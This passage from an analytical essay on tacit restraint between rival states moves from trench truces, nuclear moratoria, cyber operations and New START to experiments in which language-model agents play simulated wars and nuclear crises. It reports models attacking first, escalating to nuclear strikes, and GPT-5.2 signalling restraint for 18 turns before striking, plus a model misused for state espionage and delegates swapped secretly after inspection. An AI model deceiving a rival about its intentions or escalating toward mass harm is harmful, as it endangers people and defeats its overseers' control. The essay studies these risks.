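Headquarters eventually ordered raids on enemy trenches to kill or capture the men there, an order that soldiers could not evade. They could fake a bombardment by aiming wide, but a raid produced prisoners or casualties, and if there were neither, commanders knew the men had not tried. Raids also killed men who had been keeping the truce, and their comrades wanted revenge. Axelrod argues that the raids destroyed the truces because the two sides could no longer respond to each other in a measured way.

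The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. A man who fires from a trench exposes himself, so he has an immediate reason not to shoot, whatever the enemy would do later. This is plausible for riflemen but less so for artillery crews, who ran little risk when they shelled a ration road. The snipers' displays would also have been pointless if nobody had needed deterring.

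The truces are the closest historical match to the pricing experiments, because the same opponents met many times a day and the victim of a small breach could punish it at once. But the restraint came from British and German soldiers acting against orders, not from their governments. A delegate that faithfully pursued its government's aims would have carried out the raids.

### Nuclear tests and bomb material

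Governments themselves held back in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. Both sides hurried to finish their tests before that date. The Soviet Union then exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. Britain also stopped, and none of the three tested again for almost three years.

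Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere by collecting debris from the air. Small underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and negotiators in Geneva spent much of their time on this problem. The limit was also less clear than it looked. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of experiments that released a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and the American government did not count these experiments as tests.

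In late August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than fifty others by early November, including the largest ever built. The United States answered with an underground test within two weeks but did not begin a series of atmospheric tests until the following April. A test series takes months to prepare, so the side that planned the breach gained a lead that the other could not quickly close. When the Senate approved a treaty banning atmospheric tests in 1963, the American military insisted on keeping facilities ready to resume them, which would shorten the delay next time.

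The moratorium shows that rival governments can hold back for years without a binding agreement and can forgive an early breach. It was hardly tacit, however, because both governments announced what they would do and their diplomats met in Geneva throughout.

The parallel cuts of 1964 limited the production of material for bombs. In January President Johnson announced that the United States would close four plutonium reactors and cut enriched uranium production by a quarter. On 20 April he announced further cuts, which would bring the total reduction to 20 per cent for plutonium and 40 per cent for enriched uranium over four years. The same day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to make substantially less uranium for weapons over the next several years. Britain made a similar announcement.

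Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could inspect the other's plants, and neither had named a punishment for cheating. The United States already had more material than its planned weapons needed, so its cuts barely count as restraint. The cuts also did little to slow the arms race. By the usual outside estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 5,000 warheads in 1964 to about 40,000 in 1986.

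### Bargaining through weapons

George Downs and David Rocke studied such episodes more generally in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). They define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence a rival's choices through behaviour instead of diplomacy, and they used game theory and computer simulations to find when it can slow an arms race. They concluded that it can work only under fairly restrictive conditions, because a state is usually uncertain about both what its rival wants and what its rival has done.

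The two kinds of uncertainty call for cuts of different sizes. A state that doubts its rival's intentions will want to begin with a small cut, so that it loses little if the rival takes advantage. But if the rival's intelligence estimates are off by 10 per cent, the rival may miss a cut of 5 per cent or mistake it for an error in the estimate. A cut large enough to be unmistakable is dangerous for the state that makes it. The moratorium avoided this problem because a test either happens or doesn't. The cuts of 1964 did not, so public announcements were needed to make them clear to the other side.

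Errors also accumulate if each state simply copies what it thinks the other did last. Suppose two states begin with restraint, choose once a year and each misread the other one time in twenty. After ten years, the chance that a given state is holding back has fallen to 67 per cent, and it continues to fall towards 50 per cent. A state can slow this decline by overlooking doubtful breaches, as Eisenhower overlooked a clear one, but a rival that wants more than safety may then exploit its patience.

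### Constant contact in cyberspace

Cyber operations come closer than any other state rivalry to the pace of algorithmic pricing. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, the American strategists Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argue that tacit limits on these operations are already forming. Rivals' networks are interconnected, so each state is always within reach of the others, a condition Fischerkeller and Harknett call constant contact. It gives states many chances to show by their actions what they will and will not do, which is how Schelling thought enemies could reach limits without trusting each other. Explicit deals have done badly by comparison. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal intellectual property through computer networks for commercial gain, yet later evidence pointed to sustained spying on American companies by operatives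 in China.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) argue in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* that states have tacitly accepted a lower bound of inactivity and an upper bound just short of operations whose effects would equal those of an armed attack. They call this range "agreed competition", a term adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "agreed battle". A review in War on the Rocks places a wide range of operations below the upper bound, including North Korea's thefts of cryptocurrency and the American and Israeli sabotage of Iranian centrifuges. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that states have not yet settled which operations within the bounds are acceptable.

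This differs from tacit collusion. Sellers who undercut each other every day would not be colluding just because they never burned down each other's warehouses. Fischerkeller and Harknett also do not think the threat of punishment keeps states below the ceiling. They think states stay there because a long campaign of small operations can gain them a great deal without the losses of war. They recommend frustrating a rival's campaigns instead of threatening to retaliate. Another article in War on the Rocks, which supports the same strategy, argues that most states behave less like bargainers than like a power that seizes something and presents its rival with a fait accompli.

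Researchers have counted how often cyber operations escalate. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found that only 20 had used cyber operations against each other. They counted 110 incidents, grouped into 45 disputes, and most were mild. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, covered 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016. In 89 of these, about a third, the victim responded with its own cyber operation within a year, and 54 of those responses were low-level, such as defacing websites.

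These numbers support the claim that cyber operations seldom escalate out of control. They give much less support to the idea that fear of retaliation prevents escalation, since two in three operations drew no visible reply in kind. Fear of retaliation may still deter the most severe operations, because states might respond very harshly to one that caused mass casualties. Hardly any state has tried such an operation, so the data contain almost no evidence either way.

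Quick contact also does not guarantee quick responses. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), compared 1,841 cyber attacks with more than 26,000 physical operations from the early years of the fighting in Ukraine. The cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides struggled to respond to battlefield events.

All these counts include only operations that became public. A government may conceal an intrusion to avoid embarrassment or to keep watching the intruder, and it may retaliate in secret. The published record could therefore miss both attacks and retaliation, and nobody knows in what proportion.

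A count of attacks also leaves out preparations for them. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of some essential services for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war. A list of disruptive attacks would omit this kind of intrusion and so suggest restraint, although the intrusion is closer to building missiles. If both sides gain such access to each other's networks, the calm may last until one of them decides to use it.

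The calm can also be explained without a tacit bargain. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber weapons are poor tools for escalation. An attacker may need months to get into a particular network, the effects are often temporary and hard to predict, and secrecy allows a victim's leaders to let an incident pass without losing face. Public attitudes may help too. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. If these explanations are right, restraint depends on the technology's current limits and could weaken as attacks become more reliable.

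Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves name three dangers. A state may try to make very disruptive operations acceptable, rivals may disagree about what is allowed and escalate without meaning to, and a state that keeps losing ground may decide to fight while it still can. Jim Miller and Neal Pollard, writing in Lawfare, welcome the idea of tacit bargaining but reject an agreed competition confined to cyberspace. Their objection also matters for the statistics, because a state can answer a cyber operation with sanctions, arrests or bombs, which a count of cyber replies would miss.

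In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Espionage remains below the ceiling, but the studies with the best data end in 2016, when people still did most of this work by hand, so they are a weak guide to how often rivals will misread each other when both sides use software to run their campaigns.

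### Warhead limits after New START

Nuclear weapons provide a current test of restraint without a treaty. New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, as Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and an American official then rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal".

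Russia held back anyway. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did, and that it had reason to think the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. This condition is almost exactly the rule in the textbook model of collusion. Russia had also promised to respect the limits voluntarily when it suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, and according to the Russian foreign ministry, the United States then announced that it would do the same.

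The two sides can see only some of each other's moves. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot look inside a missile to see how many warheads it carries. Russia has sent no data since September 2022, when it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department concluded that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit during much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *The Aftermath* that American intelligence reached this conclusion without inspectors. The Biden administration's 2024 nuclear strategy still did not order an increase in deployed American weapons.

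Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia had about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed in March 2026, but they judge that it appears to be within the treaty's limits, which allow 1,550. Most of the gap comes from bombers, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the estimate includes the roughly 200 weapons stored at bomber bases. Missiles alone account for 1,596 warheads, 46 over the limit. An outside estimate is too rough for a difference of that size to be evidence of cheating, and Russia's rivals may have the same difficulty.

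Both countries could add warheads from storage. The table combines estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and from Kristensen and colleagues.

| | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bombers** | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
| **Submarines** | 400–500 | 200–300 | Months |
| **Land-based missiles** | Up to 400 | About 400 | Probably years |

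Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator for New START, warned the Senate that Russia might be able to add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. If so, the United States would have reason not to start a race to add warheads, even if it had no wish to cooperate.

There is no public sign that either the United States or Russia has started to increase its deployed warheads. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the American number at about 1,770 in February, and *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Arms Control Association, 2026) put it at about 1,800 in August. Both are rounded estimates, so the difference does not show an increase. According to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for Russian state television, a Russian envoy complained in July that the United States was ready to use its reserve warheads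 and to convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role. The envoy admitted that it was not yet talking of directly increasing its warheads. In October an American analyst was still urging the administration to take that step, in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026).

So the limits seem to have held for ten months, but fear of a Russian reply is only one possible reason. Both countries planned their new weapons assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits, and both programmes are badly delayed. The Federation of American Scientists notes that loading extra warheads across the whole American missile force would take staff and money the programme can hardly spare. It would also give submarine crews less flexibility, because each missile they fired would carry more warheads.

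American officials who want more warheads usually point to the growth of China's arsenal, which Russian restraint does nothing to slow. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russia's one-year offer expires in February 2027.

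The two countries were in this position before, after they signed the SALT II treaty in 1979 and the US Senate never approved it. Both largely kept to its limits anyway, and in 1982 Ronald Reagan promised not to undercut them as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Each side could verify most of the numbers by satellite. Reagan later accused the Soviet Union of several violations, and in November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded one limit by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet government protested but said it would keep to the limits for the time being. In both cases, diplomats had already spent years negotiating the limits. The rivals had to keep to them without a binding treaty, which is easier than settling on limits without talking.

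### What the cases have in common

Restraint lasted longest where the limit was simple and a breach was hard to miss, as with nuclear explosions. In nearly every case it also depended on communication. Governments made announcements or inherited limits from a treaty, and even in the trenches, soldiers leaving the line explained the local rules to their replacements. The pricing algorithms had no such communication, so history offers little support for the strictest version of the third premise, in which rivals settle on a limit through their moves alone.

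Governments were also much slower to punish than the pricing programs, which responded in the next period. Eisenhower let two Soviet tests pass, the United States did not answer a possible excess of Russian warheads with more of its own, and most recorded cyber operations drew no cyber reply. This may have been sensible leniency towards doubtful or minor breaches, or the rivals may have been held back by something other than the threat of punishment. Only the soldiers in the trenches regularly answered small breaches at once.

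When restraint ended, the cause was often something other than the two sides' responses to each other. Generals ordered the raids, and the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. If the United States adds warheads in the next few years, China may well be the main reason. Two sellers in a simulated market have no superiors and no other disputes, so the experiments can't show how restraint would hold up under such pressures.

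Historians can also study only restraint that lasted long enough for someone to notice it. Suppose half of all tacit arrangements are fragile, with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and the other half are sturdy, with a 5 per cent chance. On average, 27.5 per cent fail in the first year. Among those that survive for three years, 87 per cent are sturdy, and only about 11 per cent fail in the following year. A researcher who studied only these survivors would underestimate the failure rate of new arrangements by more than half.

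Some successes are also missing from the record. A government that decides against a new weapon because it fears how a rival would respond may never announce the decision, and the rival may never learn of it. Archives contain far more about the weapons states built than about those they chose not to build, so a list of known cases cannot show how often rivals restrain each other.

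## AI agents in simulated conflicts and as delegates of states

The fourth premise is that AI delegates would find the restrained outcome and keep to it. The historical cases described so far cannot be used to test this, because people made the decisions in them. Researchers have instead placed language model agents in simulated conflicts, where many have shown much less restraint than the agents that set prices.

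### A game that ends with the first attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same language model play a simple game of war and peace. In each period every agent either attacked or did nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. In the baseline version, two agents played for up to ten periods without knowing the limit. Three other versions each changed one thing: they added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or let the agents post messages to each other. Four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war.

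| | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| **Three agents** | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81 |
| **Known end** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Messages** | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 started in period 1, before either agent had seen the other act. Even when the agents knew that the game would last ten periods, 60 of the 80 wars started in period 1.

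The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with an attack counting as cheating, but they gave no numbers and did not specify whether payoffs added up across periods. If payoffs do add up, with the values used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0) and nothing after the game ends, an agent that attacks a peaceful rival in period 1 gets 5, while ten periods of peace bring 30. Keeping the peace is then better if the chance that the rival will keep it too is greater than 1 in 26. If the ranking instead describes a single final result, attacking is better whatever the rival does.

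The models may have understood the game differently. GPT-5 justified attacking as a way to rule out the worst payoff, whereas Sonnet wrote that an attack would give up ongoing good outcomes for a single better one.

The missing numbers also matter when the agents know which period is the last. Gemini reasoned backwards from period 10 and concluded that attacking from the start was the only rational strategy. That is correct with the payoffs above, because an agent that expects war in period 10 gets 5 by attacking in period 9 and only 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting. But if being the only attacker brought 3.5 instead of 5, waiting would be better, and peace could last until the final period. Both sets of payoffs have the same ranking, so Gemini applied a textbook argument without the numbers it requires.

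In the pricing experiments, a seller that undercut its rival had to face the rival's next price. Here an attack ends the game, like a first strike that always disarms the victim, so nobody can punish the attacker. Only the value of continued peace gives an agent a reason to hold back. The high rate of war therefore does not show how these models would behave if they expected retaliation.

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. If each agent had attacked as often as in the baseline, independently of the others, the rate of war would have risen from 65 to about 71 per cent. It rose to 81 per cent, and most of the increase beyond 71 per cent came from Sonnet.

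The content of the agents' messages explains little of the drop to 42.5 per cent in the version with messages. According to Chupilkin, agents could read a message only in later periods, yet 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in period 1. Fewer agents attacked in period 1, before they had read anything, so the prospect of communicating, or the mention of it in the instructions, seems to have been enough to reduce attacks.

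### A simulated nuclear crisis

An earlier experiment suggested that language models tend to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested showed some escalation, and arms races were common.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer contests between two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a leader chose a nuclear step, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with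 a harsher one. The other side saw only the result and could not tell that it was an accident.

By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The first figure appears to include games with a strategic threat but no actual strike, because such threats rank higher on the scale. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated lesser nuclear steps that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

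Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above tactical use.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Against other models, it won none of its games without a deadline and six of eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched several nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, citing GPT-5.2's record of not doing what it announced. A delegate's past restraint may therefore be a poor guide to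 how it will act near a deadline.

This fits the reasoning about a known last round, but the games with deadlines also used different stories from the games without them. In one, defeat meant the destruction of the government. In another, the instructions to both leaders stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. The sample is also small, with 21 games to compare three models in seven scenarios.

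The rules also make the lack of concessions less surprising. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the two sides had no joint benefit to protect through tacit collusion. Several scenarios also warned that backing down would encourage challengers or drive allies away. Payne suggests that the models may have learned in training to avoid capitulating, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. They may also simply have been following their instructions.

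One game came closer to mutual restraint. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns in a dispute over the loyalty of allies, and neither did more than hint at nuclear weapons, although one slowly lost territory. When two copies of Claude played a contest between a rising and a declining power, their game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven. Using the same model on both sides evidently does not guarantee restraint.

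### Why the conflict results differ from the pricing results

The market and war experiments differ in too many respects besides their setting to show that language models restrain themselves in markets and attack in wars.

| | Can the victim respond to a breach? | Can both sides gain from restraint? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pricing market of Fish and colleagues** | Yes, in the next period | Yes | Prices above the competitive level |
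| **Chupilkin's war game** | No, the game ends | Yes, if the benefits of peace add up | War in 65% of baseline games |
| **Payne's nuclear crisis** | Yes, unless it has already lost | No, the contest is for territory | Tactical nuclear use or worse in 95% of games |

The experiments also used different models and instructions, and only the pricing agents had hundreds of periods to adjust. To find the cause, an experimenter would have to keep the model and payoffs fixed and change one feature at a time, such as whether a breach ends the game or whether the instructions mention missiles instead of prices.

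*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides part of such a comparison. It gave 15 models a large set of dilemmas, each played once against a copy of the same model. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas presented as stories about subjects such as autonomous weapons or election manipulation, both sides cooperated 47 per cent of the time. When the stories were removed and only the payoffs were left, models cheated about 91 per cent of the time. The stories made the models more cooperative on average, so warlike subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the aggression in the other simulations. Chupilkin's instructions contained little besides rules and ranked outcomes, which may have encouraged the models to attack.

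With the stories, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. These games had only one round, so Claude's restraint cannot have come from fear of retaliation. Cobben and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found more arguments about everyone's welfare where the outcome was good for both sides, and more about maximising one's own payoff where it was not. Such restraint could be valuable between states, but a government might see it as disloyal, because a delegate that faithfully pursued its state's aims would show restraint only if those aims gave it a reason to.

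Five of the 15 models reached mutual restraint less often in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2's rate was 59 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas and 31 per cent in stag hunts. A faithful delegate should find restraint easier in a stag hunt, because it gains nothing by cheating a restrained rival. For states that want only safety, this result is more worrying than cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides could have had the outcome they liked best.

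Small changes to the prompt may also alter these percentages. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every agent received the same description of itself as a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff, and only the layout of the description varied. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

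Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should not draw conclusions from such simulations until they have checked how much changes of this kind affect the results. Chupilkin replies to such criticism that nobody can test every possible wording, and that a third agent and a known end each had effects in the same direction in all four models. That is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between versions of the game, but a much weaker one of the 65 per cent figure, which a different layout might have changed considerably. The pricing results have the same weakness, since changing a few phrases also changed how much Fish and colleagues' agents earned.

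### Where a delegate's restraint would come from

A Q-learning program has to cheat many times to learn that cheating leaves it worse off, and no state could risk that in real disputes. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of their settings. At one decision a day, that would take more than 2,300 years. A delegate would therefore have to train in simulation.

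The delegate would then learn whatever the simulation assumed. In the earlier first-strike example, a very patient state held back only if an attack had less than a two-thirds chance of disarming its rival. Such a delegate could learn to keep the peace in a simulation that set the chance at 60 per cent, but would learn to attack in one that set it at 70 per cent. Real experience could not correct the mistake until it was too late. The simulated rival matters too, because a delegate will learn to exploit restraint if the rival never retaliates and to strike first if the rival always attacks. Restraint learned this way would be only as reliable as the designers' untested guesses about such a war.

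Language models start with knowledge of strategy learned from a great deal of writing on the subject. The agents in Chupilkin's game used terms from game theory, and those in Payne's discussed escalation ladders and the advantages of seeming unpredictable. This knowledge could let delegates recognise a limit or a threat without first learning its meaning through conflict. But the same writing contains arguments for both striking first and reciprocity, and the instructions may determine which a model applies.

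AI delegates may also differ from people in which uses of nuclear weapons they rule out. Payne found that the models treated all-out nuclear war as a boundary but smaller nuclear strikes as ordinary tools of pressure. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that has helped to restrain human leaders, or that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because no crisis has tested it severely enough. Under either explanation, a state could not assume that a delegate trained on human writing would rule out the same actions as its leaders.

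### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

Rival states would probably train their delegates separately, so the delegates might first meet in a real dispute. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained pricing programs new partners, most of the collusion disappeared and returned only after further learning. For states, the danger would come during that relearning. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn also found that collusion broke down with new partners. Collusion survived better when the programs had fewer strategies to choose from, because they could not adapt as closely to one rival.

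Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked which pricing programs firms would choose if they knew their program would face one it had not trained with. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and defined three types. The first type colluded little even with its training partner. The second colluded but was easy to exploit, and the third colluded and did well against an opponent's best reply. Each firm chose a type and how quickly its program should adapt. Luo and colleagues looked for equilibria, pairs of choices that neither firm would want to change on its own.

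When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, collusion persisted. After 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, the profit gain was about 0.7 in one equilibrium and 0.5 in another. So programs can collude with unfamiliar programs if their owners choose them with that in mind and let them keep adapting.

Two of the other results are less encouraging for states. Collusion weakened when programs started with low estimates of what they could earn, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a belief that the rival is unlikely to cooperate. Hostile states would have good reason to start with that belief. Collusion also failed to persist when one seller's costs were a fifth lower. The lower-cost seller did best with a program that competed, while its rival chose one that was hard to exploit. Calvano and colleagues found high profits with an even larger cost difference, but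 their two sellers used the same learning settings. If firms can choose their own software, the one with the cost advantage has less reason to choose a restrained program, and the same could be true of a stronger state.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the trained pairs relied on credible threats, meaning punishments that would be in the punisher's own interest to carry out. A program may carry out a punishment that leaves it worse off because its rule requires it. A government that saw its delegate preparing such a punishment could intervene, and a rival that expected this would have less to fear from cheating.

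Luo and colleagues also tested language models, in a smaller market with four prices and 50 periods. With no record of earlier play, GPT-5 Mini set the competitive price unless the game started with high prices. They could not reproduce the collusion that Fish and colleagues had found, partly because the older models were no longer available. But GPT-5 Mini came close to full collusion when its instructions included a record of successful cooperation with a different partner. One version received advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it, along with a record of play against tit for tat, a rule that copies the other player's last move. Against some opponents, this version restored cooperation by repeatedly trying a high price after a long period of competition.

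A government might use a similar method to prepare a delegate for a cautious rival. In a military crisis, however, repeatedly offering restraint to a hostile rival could be far more damaging than losing sales for a few periods.

Testing the delegates together before deployment would be safer. SIPRI points out that developers still do most AI safety evaluations in their own laboratories, and that no framework requires or enables them to test their agents against other companies' agents. It proposes secure, neutral environments for such tests. But rival armed forces would have much more to hide than companies do, and a test realistic enough to be useful could show each side how to defeat the other's delegate.

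### Governments can replace their delegates

A state dealing with a rival's delegate also has to consider the government behind it. A new leader might change the delegate's aims or replace it with a more aggressive one. Suppose there is a probability s in each period that this happens, that the other side notices at once, and that both then cheat for ever. The textbook condition for restraint becomes

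δ(1 − s) ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The possibility of replacement has the same effect as a lower discount factor. If δ is 0.95 per year and the payoffs are 5 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual cheating, restraint requires an effective discount factor of at least 0.5 and can survive an annual risk of replacement of up to 47 per cent. If cheating alone brought 21, the limit would be about 5 per cent. Ordinary changes of government would therefore do little harm when the temptation to cheat is small, but they could make restraint impossible when it is large.

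These figures are optimistic because they assume the other side notices the change. Elections and coups are usually visible, but a government could secretly alter a delegate's instructions within minutes. The new delegate could then exploit the trust the old one had built to launch a disarming attack, and its rival might never have a chance to respond.

A government could try to reassure its rival by making its delegate impossible to alter, which might also make its threats more believable. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may gain credibility because people have less control over them. But the government would also be unable to correct its delegate. In Payne's simulation, accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. A delegate locked into a rule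 of retaliation would punish such accidents even when its government knew they were accidents.

### Delegates that read each other's programs

Software might offer a form of commitment that people cannot easily match. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing its move. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. A player who submits anything else against it faces a rival that cheats, and can get at most 1.

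Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that repetition cannot prevent a nuclear war, because such a war happens only once. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate without a later round for punishment, because each adjusts its move before the other can benefit from cheating. In principle, this would remove the largest obstacle to applying the logic of collusion to war, which is that the victim of an attack may be unable to retaliate.

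Comparing texts is too fragile for real use, because a single different character would lead both programs to cheat. A more flexible program would predict what its opponent will do, but if each begins by running the other, neither finishes. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates 1 per cent of the time. In the remaining 99 per cent, it simulates its opponent's program facing it and copies the resulting move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Every level has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy that move. A player whose program always cheats would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 against this program, instead of 3.

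The promise has to be conditional. When Cobben and colleagues offered models binding agreements in Chicken, the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6 to 38 per cent. Models often pressed ahead once they learned the other side would yield. A program that reads its opponent's code avoids this by cooperating only when it predicts cooperation in return, apart from a small chance, such as the 1 per cent above, that it cooperates regardless.

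States that could read each other's programs would not necessarily choose cooperative ones. Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium, as permanent cheating is in the repeated game. Two copies of the same language model may also choose differently. In 25 of Chupilkin's 80 baseline games, one copy attacked while the other did nothing. This is almost exactly the number expected if each copy had chosen independently, with its model's usual chance of attacking. A state that read its rival's code would then learn the probability of an attack but not whether one was coming, unless the program included a rule that ensured a matching move.

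A large neural network is also much harder to interpret than a program of a few lines. One state could run a copy of its rival's delegate to see how it behaves, but it would need to know what information the real delegate receives, including secret intelligence. It could also use the copy to search for situations where the delegate fails to respond to an attack. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms control, where inspections open enough to prove compliance also expose weaknesses.

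Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a more gradual approach, in which players take turns giving up options and verify each step before taking the next. Delegates could do this by adding lines of code that rule out certain actions, one at a time. Each side would risk less at each step, as in Jervis's proposal to divide large transactions into small ones. In the models Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, some games have no sequence of steps that both players would complete, but cooperation is always attainable if players can give up choosing at random.

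All these schemes require each state to know that the program it has read is the one its rival will use. A government could show inspectors a restrained delegate and then run a different one. Even a genuine delegate binds only the forces under its control, so a government could leave it in charge of the missiles and order an attack by other means. States would also have to exchange programs and agree on how to verify them, which would be arms control rather than tacit restraint.
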